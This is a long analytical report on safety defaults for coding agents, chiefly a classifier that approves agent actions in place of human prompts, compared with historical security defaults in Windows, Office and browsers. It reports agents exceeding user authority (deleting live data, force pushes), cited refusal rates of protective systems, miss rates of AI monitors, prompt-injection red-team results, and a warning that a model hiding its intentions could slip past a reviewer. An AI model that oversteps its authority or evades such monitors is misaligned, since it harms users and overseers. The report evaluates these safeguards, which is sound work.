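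The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't be the main reason they did poorly, since they missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. They may have already had a habit of clicking "yes", found the prompts hard to judge, or not cared much about the result.

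The last explanation is a serious problem for the comparison. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. By the economic reasoning that Herley applied to security advice, skipping the prompts was sensible for them. A developer with a real production database has much more reason to read them. The experiment probably underestimates how carefully such developers read the prompts, but we can't tell by how much.

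The dangerous commands may also have been unusually easy for the classifier to catch. It judges actions largely by comparing them with what the user asked for, and the commands the researchers inserted may have been unrelated to the task. When a real agent goes too far, the action usually grows out of the task and looks more reasonable. Anthropic also didn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment, though it had measured that separately in March. The detection rate means little without that figure, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

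The most important gap is that Anthropic compared the classifier only with its existing prompts. It did not test a prompt that shows a command's likely effects, a product that asks about far fewer actions, or a default sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* had already presented sandboxing as a way to make commands safer while reducing prompts. The experiment is good evidence that the classifier protects inattentive users better than the old prompts did, but it can't show that the classifier is the best default Anthropic could have chosen.

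### The vendors' other evidence

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, when most users still had to choose auto mode themselves. It took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Production-level harm (such as rows deleted from a live database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

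These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the pipeline flagged each kind. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm was more common in auto mode. Long unattended runs might well attract more flags. Users also weren't randomly assigned to a mode. In March, Anthropic had told them not to rely on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, and anyone who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval, which would make auto mode look better than it is. The result is encouraging, but much weaker evidence than the experiment.

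Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the new attacks that the earlier version missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the earlier version caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

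The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. If the classifier had also missed 12 percent of the new attacks at first, the two changes would leave it missing nearly 8 percent, so most of the improvement seems to have carried over. Apollo describes the work as a pilot to develop its methods. It confirms that Anthropic implemented the recommendations but gives no miss rates of its own.

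Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test resistance to injected instructions. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each on products available in July. These were the results:

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, on average | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
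| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The attacks on Claude almost never worked even in bypass mode. This is strong evidence that the models themselves resist the attacks, but it shows very little about the classifier, which had hardly anything left to stop. The Codex rows differ more, but full access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection instead of the vendors' versions, which have built-in safeguards, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

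A score of zero also doesn't mean no attack can work. Repeating one scenario ten times gives much less information than testing ten different ones. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Rehberger reported on 26 August that attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in three or four runs out of five, and cautioned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate.

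The error rates that Anthropic published in March are less favorable and more informative. They show how often each stage of the classifier was wrong on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
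| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms by about 95 percent but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic could have chosen a stricter balance and accepted more interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push.

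The 17 percent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic has since changed the classifier but has not published a new figure for this kind of action.

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent, most blocks will be mistakes if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would correctly block about eight and wrongly block about 40. The mistaken blocks are tolerable because Claude usually tries another route, but they make counts of blocked actions hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but many of those blocks could have been mistakes.

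OpenAI's figures for Auto-review, from April, look similar. The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that OpenAI employees had approved. It denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which the agent went too far, and 99.3 percent of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included deletion and tampering with data, the injection figure fell to 90.2 percent. They attribute the drop mostly to cases that weren't serious enough to block. On MonitoringBench, a set of harder cases, the reviewer rejected at least one action in 96.1 percent of the records.

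OpenAI did not test people on the same cases, so its figures don't show whether Auto-review is better than the user it replaces. They also don't show which vendor has the better reviewer, because each vendor used its own test sets.

### What independent tests found

Researchers outside the companies have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release on 128 tasks in running servers and other infrastructure. The requests made the user's aim clear but deliberately left open exactly what the agent could touch or how much damage it might do. Among 253 actions that changed something, auto mode allowed 81 percent of those that exceeded the user's authority.

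Part of the problem was that more than a third of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 32 percent of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent figure, because they chose much harder tasks. But real users do write vague requests, and those who do are also the most likely to rely on the default.

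In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents caused harm. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who surveyed users of coding agents.) On 682 ordinary development tasks with a hidden danger, 19.7 percent ended in harm without approval and 14.8 percent in auto mode. On 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command runs a program that damages the user's files, the figures were 71.6 and 62.7 percent.

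This study tests Anthropic's design more than its product, because the team ran auto mode through the official Claude Code program but used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent. It also ran each task only once and used a different harness for the runs without approval. Still, the 102 tasks show a limit that a better model can't fully remove. A reviewer that sees only the command that starts a program has to guess whether the program itself is dangerous.

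A person at an approval prompt has the same problem. The team's system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy and shows the reviewing model what changed. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier, harm on those tasks fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent. The same information could probably make approval prompts much more useful to people, although the researchers didn't test this.

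In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much unnecessary access five protective systems leave open. They took 97 office, travel and banking tasks and offered each system thousands of actions that the task didn't need. They weighted the actions by harm, so an irreversible payment counted 27 times as much as a harmless read. By this measure, auto mode left 30 percent of the unneeded access open, compared with 8 to 13 percent for the other four systems in their standard setups. A crude rule that allowed every tool the task used, with any inputs, would have left 36 percent open.

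Auto mode also refused the fewest legitimate actions, about 1 to 3 percent of a shared sample, while the other systems refused between 5 and 40 percent. Anthropic seems to have chosen a classifier that rarely interrupts, which is consistent with the low false alarm rate it reported in March. However, the tasks did not involve programming, and an unnecessary action isn't always dangerous.

These tests show that the 89 percent figure from Anthropic's experiment shouldn't be applied to every kind of work. The classifier does well when a command is plainly dangerous or has nothing to do with the request, and much worse when the danger depends on information it doesn't have. The tests don't show that auto mode is worse than prompts, because none of them included human reviewers.

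### Fixed limits or a model's judgment

The programmer Simon Willison objected to the whole approach of auto mode on the day Anthropic introduced it. He doesn't trust AI-based protections against injected instructions because they are "non-deterministic by nature", meaning that the same input can produce different results. He wants agents to run by default in a sandbox that predictably restricts access to files and network connections.

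Sharma and colleagues ran auto mode repeatedly on identical inputs and found that about 4 to 5 percent of the verdicts changed from one run to the next. An agent that tries several versions of a blocked action may therefore get one through, which is a good reason for both vendors to limit repeated attempts.

Willison softened his position a little in August, after Anthropic published its experiment. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through, and wanted more independent confirmation of the results on injected instructions. He still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

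Cat Wu of Anthropic had already answered part of this in a public conversation with Willison in the summer, saying that auto mode did far better than "the average human reviewer" on the main risks. That answers people who prefer prompts, but not people who want a sandbox. Anthropic's answer to the second group is its practical objection from March that sandboxes need too much maintenance.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" and don't expect systems like it ever to provide firm guarantees. Their testers misled it into approving commands. They also warn that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or act entirely inside the sandbox.

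A fixed limit can't take an action's purpose into account. A sandbox that allows connections to GitHub can't distinguish a push of the right code from a push of a company's secrets, while a classifier can try to. But if a classifier wrongly approves a deletion command, the user can lose every file the command reaches, while a sandbox would have limited the damage to one folder.

A vendor can use both a model reviewer and a sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own use of Codex with Auto-review turned on, a mandatory sandbox, and a network policy that allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Claude Code also lets users combine auto mode with its sandbox. Willison's argument is therefore strongest as a criticism of Anthropic's default, which gives new users the classifier without the sandbox. They have to know the sandbox exists to turn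 it on.

### Who gains from the change

Users who approve nearly everything without reading gain the most when a model replaces the prompt, because even a classifier with a high miss rate on ambiguous tasks catches more than they do. The gain is probably greatest late in a long session, when the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only one dangerous command in 20.

Manual approval is safer than the classifier when the person catches a larger share of dangerous actions, and whether a careful reviewer does so depends on the work. On Anthropic's 52 real cases, the reviewer would have had to catch more than 83 percent, which is demanding. On the ambiguous infrastructure tasks, the classifier caught only about 30 percent of the dangerous actions it reviewed, and a developer who knows which database is live could easily catch more. The new default therefore erodes protection for careful users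 who do this kind of work and have configured nothing.

Careful users can avoid most of this loss by returning to Manual mode, or by staying in auto mode and writing ask rules for the few commands that worry them, such as deployments. But the default includes neither, so users have to know these options exist.

People who already use bypass mode would also be safer in auto mode, since some review is better than none, but how much safer is uncertain. In the tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues, auto mode prevented only about a quarter of the harm on ordinary development tasks and an eighth on the tasks with damaging programs. The new default also does little to switch these users to auto mode, since it generally doesn't override a starting mode they have already chosen in their settings.

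## What happened to safe defaults in operating systems and office software?

The best-known case of a loosened default in Windows is User Account Control, which Microsoft changed in 2009 to prompt less often after users complained. Several other defaults in Windows, Office and macOS became stricter. Like Anthropic, Microsoft had found that people approve nearly every request. In Windows 7 it responded by removing many prompts and letting the actions go ahead, while in Office it blocked the action and removed the easy way to approve it.

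### User Account Control in Vista

Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC), an approval prompt for changes to the system. On earlier versions, most home users had administrator rights, and so did every program they ran, including malware. In Vista, an administrator's programs start with ordinary rights. When a program needs more, Windows switches to a separate screen and asks the user to approve. Other programs can't imitate this screen, so malware can't trick the user with a fake prompt.

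Microsoft also wanted the prompts to change other companies' software. Many programs demanded administrator rights only because their developers had never had to do without them. *User Account Control*, a Microsoft article from July 2009, explains that the company designed the new kind of account to encourage developers to write programs that need only ordinary rights. David Cross, a Microsoft manager, said more bluntly at a security conference in April 2008 that the company had put UAC into Vista to annoy users.

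Microsoft adapted some old programs itself before Vista came out. Its *Reducing elevation prompts in RC1* describes small compatibility fixes, such as reporting the Windows version as XP so that a program passes a faulty version check. Fixes of this kind stopped a popular webcam program and the updater for Microsoft's own Messenger from requesting administrator rights every time the user logged on.

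*User Account Control*, an October 2008 post on Microsoft's engineering blog, gives figures from customers who had agreed to share data. Fathi, who wrote the post, was the vice president in charge of core Windows development.

| Measure | Vista at first | By August 2008, or with Service Pack 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
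| Windows components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

The number of programs causing prompts fell by 78 percent although the default hadn't changed. Fathi attributes this to developers updating their software. The share of sessions with a prompt also fell, partly because people install less software as a computer gets older. Still, the figures are good evidence that prompts can become rarer without loss of protection if the programs that trigger them stop needing special rights.

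People did not become more selective when they saw fewer prompts. The approval rate rose slightly, though it should probably have fallen if users had begun to read the remaining prompts more carefully. The comparison is rough because Fathi doesn't report how many of the requests were dangerous in either period.

The wording of the prompt seems to have been part of the problem. In one of Microsoft's laboratory studies, only 13 percent of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a Vista prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. With new designs that showed where a file came from and highlighted verified publishers, 83 percent could. Fathi doesn't report testing whether the new designs led people to refuse harmful requests, but the result suggests that some of the carelessness came from the design.

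### The quieter default in Windows 7

By 2008, Windows caused about 40 percent of all UAC prompts. Microsoft could reduce these prompts by changing its components to need fewer rights, as other companies had done with their software, or by exempting its components from prompting. Fathi promised "deeper architectural changes", but the new default in Windows 7 relied heavily on an exemption.

Microsoft's follow-up post, *User Account Control (UAC)*, names the new default "Notify me only when programs try to make changes to my computer". Windows no longer asked when an administrator changed Windows settings. To make this work, Microsoft let many of its own programs elevate automatically, gaining administrator rights without a prompt. A program qualified if Microsoft had signed it as part of Windows, it was in a protected folder, and it carried a marker requesting automatic elevation. Windows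 still prompted when other companies' programs needed administrator rights.

This was erosion by the before-and-after test, because an administrator who kept the default settings lost a prompt and got no other check in its place. But Windows 7 also gave users more choice. In Vista they could only turn UAC on or off, as Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* notes, so anyone who found the prompts unbearable had to turn them all off. Windows 7 added levels in between and kept a setting that behaved like Vista's.

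Some of the other reductions had very little downside for users. Microsoft merged several prompts about the same file operation into one, and did the same for duplicate prompts in Internet Explorer. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reports the company's estimate for all the changes together, so the figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the exemption.

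In late January 2009, the blogger Long Zheng and the developer Rafael Rivera showed that the exemption in the test version of Windows 7 let a program turn off UAC. The UAC level was a Windows setting, so changing it raised no prompt. A malicious program with ordinary rights could open the control panel for UAC, send it the keystrokes to turn UAC off, and restart the computer. Everything the user ran would then have full administrator rights.

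Microsoft defended the design at first. In *Update on UAC*, DeVaan presented the default as the product of feedback and usage data, and argued that Windows 7 and its browser were better at keeping malware off the machine. The argument is relevant because the attack needs a program that is already running, but UAC exists largely to limit what such a program can do. According to OSNews' *Microsoft buckles under pressure, changes UAC in Windows 7*, most commenters on DeVaan's post thought it missed the point. They wanted a prompt when something changed the UAC level, and one wrote that Microsoft didn't have to change anything else.

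Microsoft agreed the same day, 5 February, promising in *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* to protect the control panel from programs with ordinary rights and to ask the user before any change to the UAC level. Prince (2009), in *Microsoft Agrees to Additional Windows 7 UAC Change to Address Concerns*, called the decision "something of a reversal". Thurrott (2009), in *Microsoft backtracks on Windows 7 UAC*, complained that Microsoft had refused twice and then pretended that the changes were planned all along. The complaint is only partly fair, because Microsoft's announcement attributed the changes to "this feedback and a lot more".

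The concession left automatic elevation in place. Rivera had published a separate objection to automatic elevation on 4 February, showing that malware could get a trusted Windows program to run its code and so gain that program's rights. The concession did not prevent this second attack, which a reader raised in the comments under Zheng's post about the change, istartedsomething's *Microsoft changes Windows 7 UAC control* (2009). Microsoft released Windows 7 with automatic elevation in October 2009, and over the following years researchers and malware authors found dozens of ways to abuse it.

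Public criticism led Microsoft to restore one prompt, which appears when someone changes their UAC level. It was easy to explain and barely inconvenienced users because people rarely change that setting. Removing automatic elevation would have brought back many of the prompts that Microsoft had just spent two years trying to reduce.

### Administrator Protection

Administrator Protection, Microsoft's replacement for User Account Control (UAC), removes automatic elevation. *Administrator Protection is Coming Soon to Windows 11* reports that Microsoft announced it for business customers in November 2024 and later extended the plan to consumers.

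In the design described in Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, the user signs in with ordinary rights. When a program needs more, the user confirms with a PIN, fingerprint or face through Windows Hello. Windows then runs the program under a hidden, separate administrator account and discards the extra rights when the program closes. Under UAC, ordinary and elevated programs run under the same account and share its files and settings, which gives malware ways to interfere, but the separate account removes many of those ways.

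This protection has drawbacks for users and developers. *MSBuild 2025*, a forum copy of Microsoft's guidance for developers, warns that people may see more prompts because automatic elevation is gone. Programs also lose access to their usual settings when they run as administrator. Microsoft has advised against using the feature on computers that need Hyper-V, which runs virtual machines, or the Windows Subsystem for Linux. Many software developers use one of these, so some of the people most likely to run coding agents can't easily use the protection.

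Google Project Zero's *Windows Administrator Protection* describes nine ways a researcher found during testing to bypass the feature. Microsoft fixed them all. In October 2025, Microsoft included the feature in an optional update but then withdrew it, reportedly because of an application compatibility problem.

Microsoft began releasing it again with *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (Microsoft, 2026), which lists it as "turned off by default". According to Huculak's *Windows 11 26H1 build 28000.3086 brings major Taskbar and Start changes* (2026), the October update extends the release to version 26H1, an edition of Windows for certain new ARM computers.

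In April 2026, Microsoft still called Administrator Protection "a new security boundary" in its documentation and promised to fix reported security bugs. In the August release notes, it wrote that the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary". Microsoft normally commits to issuing security fixes for ways around a boundary, but makes no such general commitment for other defences. An administrator who installs Windows 11 in late 2026 and changes no settings still has the kind of UAC default that Microsoft chose in 2009.

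### Office macros

A macro is a small program stored inside a document, for example to fill in invoices in a spreadsheet. Criminals have used macros to spread malware since the 1990s. For years, Office blocked macros by default but showed a yellow bar with an "Enable Content" button, so attackers wrote documents that told the reader to click it.

On 7 February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office on Windows would remove the "Enable Content" button for macros in files from the internet. Office would recognise these files by the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to downloaded files. The new red bar offered only a link to more information. A user who needed the macro could still clear the label in the file's properties, but that took several steps.

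The block reached test users in April and began reaching ordinary customers in June. In early July some of them noticed the old button had returned. Microsoft confirmed in a reply to a customer that it had started reversing the change because of feedback, and apologised for starting before telling anyone. It soon added that the reversal was temporary.

The complaints came from people with legitimate macros. For example, a small company that sent customers a spreadsheet had to explain to each of them how to unblock it. Security specialists criticised Microsoft for pausing an effective protection and for doing so silently. On 20 July Microsoft resumed the block with clearer instructions for users and administrators. The protection was essentially the same, which suggests at least some of the trouble came from poor preparation.

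Proofpoint, an email security company, reported that month that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments had fallen by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. For most of that period, ordinary users did not yet have the block. Attackers seem to have begun moving away from macros when they learned the block was coming, although Microsoft's earlier decision to disable an older type of Excel macro probably contributed.

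However, Proofpoint also found that campaigns using shortcut files and containers such as disk images increased by nearly 175 percent over the same period. A disk image carried the Mark of the Web, but the files inside it often did not, so a document opened from one could avoid the block. Microsoft closed that gap in November 2022. Proofpoint's figures show that the stricter default made one method much less attractive, but they don't measure how many infections it prevented.

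### Defaults that became stricter

Windows XP originally came with its firewall off by default. The Blaster worm in August 2003 and the Sasser worm in spring 2004 each spread by connecting to a faulty Windows service, without anyone having to open a file. Microsoft had already published fixes for both faults, but millions of people hadn't installed them.

In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned the firewall on by default. The firewall blocked incoming connections that the computer had not requested, which protected even unpatched computers from most worms that spread through such connections. Some games, file-sharing programs and business tools stopped working properly. Developers could have their installers register an exception; otherwise, Windows asked the user whether to unblock the program. Most people rarely saw this prompt because few programs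 wait for outside connections.

When software came on CDs, AutoRun was a convenience that let Windows start the program named in a small file on a disc when a user inserted it. It also worked on USB sticks, and malware such as the Conficker worm of 2008 used it to spread between computers. Microsoft restricted it in Windows 7, and in February 2011 sent a similar change to older versions through Windows Update. CDs and DVDs kept the old behaviour, so most commercial installers still worked.

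Microsoft published infection figures that June for malware families that relied on AutoRun. By May, its malware removal tool was finding 59 percent fewer of these infections per scanned computer on Windows XP than in 2010, and 74 percent fewer on Vista. The comparison has no control group, and better detection may explain part of the fall. But the drop was large and came soon after the update, so the update probably caused much of it.

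Gatekeeper, a security feature of Apple's macOS, checks downloaded programs before they run for the first time. It looks for a developer's signature and for notarisation, which means Apple has scanned the program for malware. Users used to be able to override a refusal by Control-clicking the program and choosing "Open". Some malware came with pictures showing victims how to do this.

Apple removed that shortcut in macOS Sequoia in September 2024. Users now have to allow the program in the Privacy & Security settings. Developers can avoid the problem by getting their software notarised, but that requires a paid developer account, which is a burden for people who give away free programs. Some attackers adapted by telling victims to paste a command into the Terminal instead. Gatekeeper generally doesn't check a script that arrives this way.

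Microsoft is still tightening some Windows defaults. *Microsoft Will Soon Enable Memory Integrity Protection on Eligible Windows 11 PCs* (Giret, 2026) reported in September that the company was preparing to turn on a protection against attacks on the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Windows 11 will finally tell you which essential security protections your PC* (Huculak, 2026) described a page Microsoft was testing in November that lists which essential protections are inactive on a computer. Such a page could help people who turned off a protection years ago and forgot.

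Vendors sometimes leave a tightened default out of the changelog too. Neowin's *Windows 11 quietly gets a new security feature to protect system files* reports that a Windows 11 update began showing users a UAC prompt before they could open the Storage settings. Microsoft mentioned the prompt only when it revised the release notes shortly afterwards.

### What separates the cases

| Default | Direction | Who had the extra work | How software makers could adapt | Attacks before the change |
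|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAC in Windows 7, 2009 | Looser | Users, at each prompt | Stop requiring administrator rights | None that pushed Microsoft to loosen it |
| Office macros, 2022 | Stricter, after a brief reversal | People who needed macros from the internet | Sign macros and have customers trust the signature | Decades of malicious documents |
| Windows firewall, 2004 | Stricter | Users of programs that accept connections | Register an exception | Blaster and Sasser |
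| AutoRun, 2011 | Stricter | People who started software from USB sticks | Ask users to open the program themselves | Conficker and others |
| Gatekeeper override, 2024 | Stricter | Users of unnotarised programs | Submit the program to Apple | Malware with instructions for the override |

All four stricter defaults mainly affected people who did something unusual. Most people never needed to run a macro from a stranger's file, so Office could block these macros without interrupting their work. UAC affected a much wider group, and Windows components caused many of the prompts that ordinary users saw. This difference explains whether defaults became stricter or looser better than approval rates do, since users clicked through warnings in Office too.

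How long the complaints lasted depended partly on how easily the people who made the software could adapt it. A company that sold a program could fix it once for all its customers, and UAC gave it a reason to do so. Many macros, by contrast, came from accountants or office managers who had never signed code and may have left years earlier. Microsoft announced the macro block four months before it reached most customers, but many of these macro writers had probably never heard of it.

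A visible attack seems to push vendors toward safer defaults, but how quickly they act varies. Microsoft turned on the firewall by default within a year of Blaster, but it kept the one-click approval for downloaded macros for 23 years after the Melissa virus spread through Word macros in 1999. Macros were useful to paying customers, whereas few people wanted strangers to connect to their computers. Five well-known cases can't establish a general rule, particularly because less famous defaults may have changed without leaving much of a record.

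### Where the comparison with agents fails

Every UAC prompt is about whether a particular program may have administrator rights. The same programs run on millions of computers, so Microsoft could list the 50 that caused the most prompts and work through them. A coding agent, by contrast, writes new commands for each task. Its vendor can put common harmless commands on an allowlist, but no outside developer can rewrite the next command so that it no longer needs approval.

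UAC covers only a small part of what an agent's user could lose, because an agent can also do serious damage without administrator rights. It can delete the user's documents or push faulty code to a company's repository, and UAC would not show a prompt for either, even at its strictest level.

Coding agents can also prompt far more often than UAC did. UAC became notorious when half of all sessions contained at least one prompt, and a session could last all day. A coding agent can show dozens of prompts during a single task. If people found Vista's prompts intolerable, a default that prompted this often was unlikely to last, however well the vendor worded the prompts.

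If an agent blocked actions without asking, as Office does with downloaded macros, it often couldn't do its job. Blocking macros is acceptable because most people who open a document only want to read it. But someone who asks an agent to repair a program wants it to run commands, and those commands may need the network. The Windows firewall also interfered less with users' work, since it blocked only incoming connections. Codex's default network block restricts outgoing connections, which ordinary development work needs all the time.

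The firewall is still the closest precedent for an agent's sandbox, because both enforce a limit without relying on the user to judge each action. Microsoft's August 2026 update for Windows 11 added a similar limit that agent vendors can use to isolate coding agents and the code they generate. It restricts their access to files, the network and other parts of the system according to a policy. It protects users who have configured nothing only if the agent's vendor turns it on and chooses a strict enough policy.

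## What happened to safe defaults in browsers and databases?

Most of the well-known defaults in browsers and databases have become stricter since 2013. Chrome now requires the user's approval before it opens an unencrypted public website, and three popular databases that once accepted connections from anyone now reject outside connections until the owner changes a setting. The main exception is Google's 2020 promise to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, which it gave up in 2024 and 2025. When most people clicked through one of Google's warnings, much as they did with User Account Control prompts, Google fixed the warning instead of removing it.

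### Repairing an ignored warning

A website that uses HTTPS encrypts its traffic and proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document signed by an organisation that browsers trust. If the certificate fails the browser's checks, someone may be intercepting the connection, so the browser shows a full-page warning. Usually there is no attacker. The certificate may have expired, or the clock on the user's computer may be wrong. The browser generally can't tell these faults from an attack, so it lets the user decide whether to continue.

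In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to 25.4 million browser warnings between April and July 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site that spreads malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases most people turned back, which contradicts the common belief that users ignore every warning. But Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings more than twice as often as Firefox users. Akhawe and Felt considered several explanations:

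- Firefox by default remembered permanently that a user had accepted a faulty certificate, whereas Chrome soon forgot. Suppose someone leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. The click-through rate would be 50 percent in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome for exactly the same behaviour.
- On some important sites, such as PayPal, Chrome gave users no way past the warning. If users would have heeded all of those warnings anyway, this explains up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.
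- Firefox's warning looked more alarming and included a picture of a policeman.

Firefox also required three clicks to continue, compared with one in Chrome, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that this mattered much. Of the people who made the first two clicks, 84 percent made the third.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the Firefox figure for certificates comes from only about 11,000 warnings, all in test versions of the browser. Linux users and people running test versions often clicked through warnings more than others did. If that reflects technical skill, as Akhawe and Felt suggest, warnings may protect programmers who use coding agents less well than the general public.

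Google then redesigned Chrome's warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tested new versions on users of Chrome's test releases in the summer of 2014. The old warning presented leaving and continuing as equal choices. The new one had a bright blue button for leaving and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". New text in the old design raised the share of people who turned back only from 30.9 to 32.1 percent, but the new text and new design together raised it to 58.3 percent. After Google released the redesign to everyone that August, the share rose from 37 to 62 percent and was still 61 percent several months later.

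The redesign did not make people understand the danger. Felt and colleagues asked survey respondents to choose which of two things might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49 percent chose correctly, about what guessing would produce, compared with 38 percent with the old text.

Users hardly need to understand a certificate warning, because turning back is safe even if they don't know why. An agent's approval prompt is harder to fix, because a design that only steered people towards "no" would stop the work. The prompt has to help people tell good commands from bad ones, and Google's redesign failed to produce that kind of understanding.

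Google also made the warnings rarer. When a user accepts a faulty certificate, the browser can remember the decision for an hour or forever. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt compared six periods for remembering it, using 1.6 million warnings. They measured how often people turned back and a "regret rate", the share of people who had continued before but turned back when Chrome showed the same warning again.

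| How long Chrome remembered | Turned back | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarted | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Google chose a one-week memory and released the change in September 2015. Part of the improvement comes from no longer counting repeat warnings, which people are likely to click through if they have already done so once. Users didn't necessarily visit fewer faulty sites, but they did see fewer pointless warnings, which was a useful change. The regret rate shows why the memory should still expire.

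Agent vendors could apply the same expiry to "don't ask again" answers. Users would occasionally have to answer a prompt again, but they would catch some permissions they had granted in a hurry.

Many of the remaining warnings had causes that engineers could fix. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 300 million reports of certificate errors and traced over half of them to the user's device or network rather than the website. Wrong clocks were among the biggest causes on Windows. Acer and colleagues made four changes to Chrome, including more specific messages about problems the user could solve, and expected them to replace about a quarter of the warnings.

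Finally, Google turned some warnings into blocks. In 2013 about 20 percent of Chrome's certificate warnings offered no way to continue, compared with 1 percent in Firefox. Many of these blocks applied to sites that had committed to using HTTPS, where a faulty certificate is much less likely to be an innocent mistake. A company could protect its production database the same way, with a deny rule in managed settings that blocks an agent's command even if an employee would have approved it.

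These studies support keeping and improving a warning that people ignore. They don't show how many attacks the warnings stopped, because the researchers couldn't separate real attacks from false alarms. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands did count how many dangerous actions people caught.

### From a label to a question for unencrypted pages

Plain HTTP pages have no encryption, so anyone in control of the network can read or change them. Browsers loaded them for decades without warning users. In January 2017, Chrome began to show a "Not secure" label on HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. It extended the label to all HTTP pages in July 2018.

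The label appears only after the browser has connected, when an attacker may already have seen or altered the data. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the most important reason for going further than the label. Many HTTP connections also last only a moment before the site redirects the browser to an HTTPS page, so the label never appears.

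*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015. Google could not reasonably have warned users about every HTTP page then, because most page loads would have triggered a warning. By about 2020, the share using HTTPS had reached 95 to 99 percent. Free certificates helped a great deal, because many site owners had avoided HTTPS as expensive or fiddly. The nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing them to the public in late 2015.

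The HTTPS share then stopped rising, and the remaining few percent of page loads is still a lot. Thompson and colleagues reduced the number of prompts by having Chrome show them only for sites the user hasn't visited before or hasn't visited recently. Chrome also skips private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because trusted certificates are hard to get for them. Excluding private addresses from the count raises the HTTPS share from 84 to nearly 97 percent on Linux and from 95 to 98 percent on Windows.

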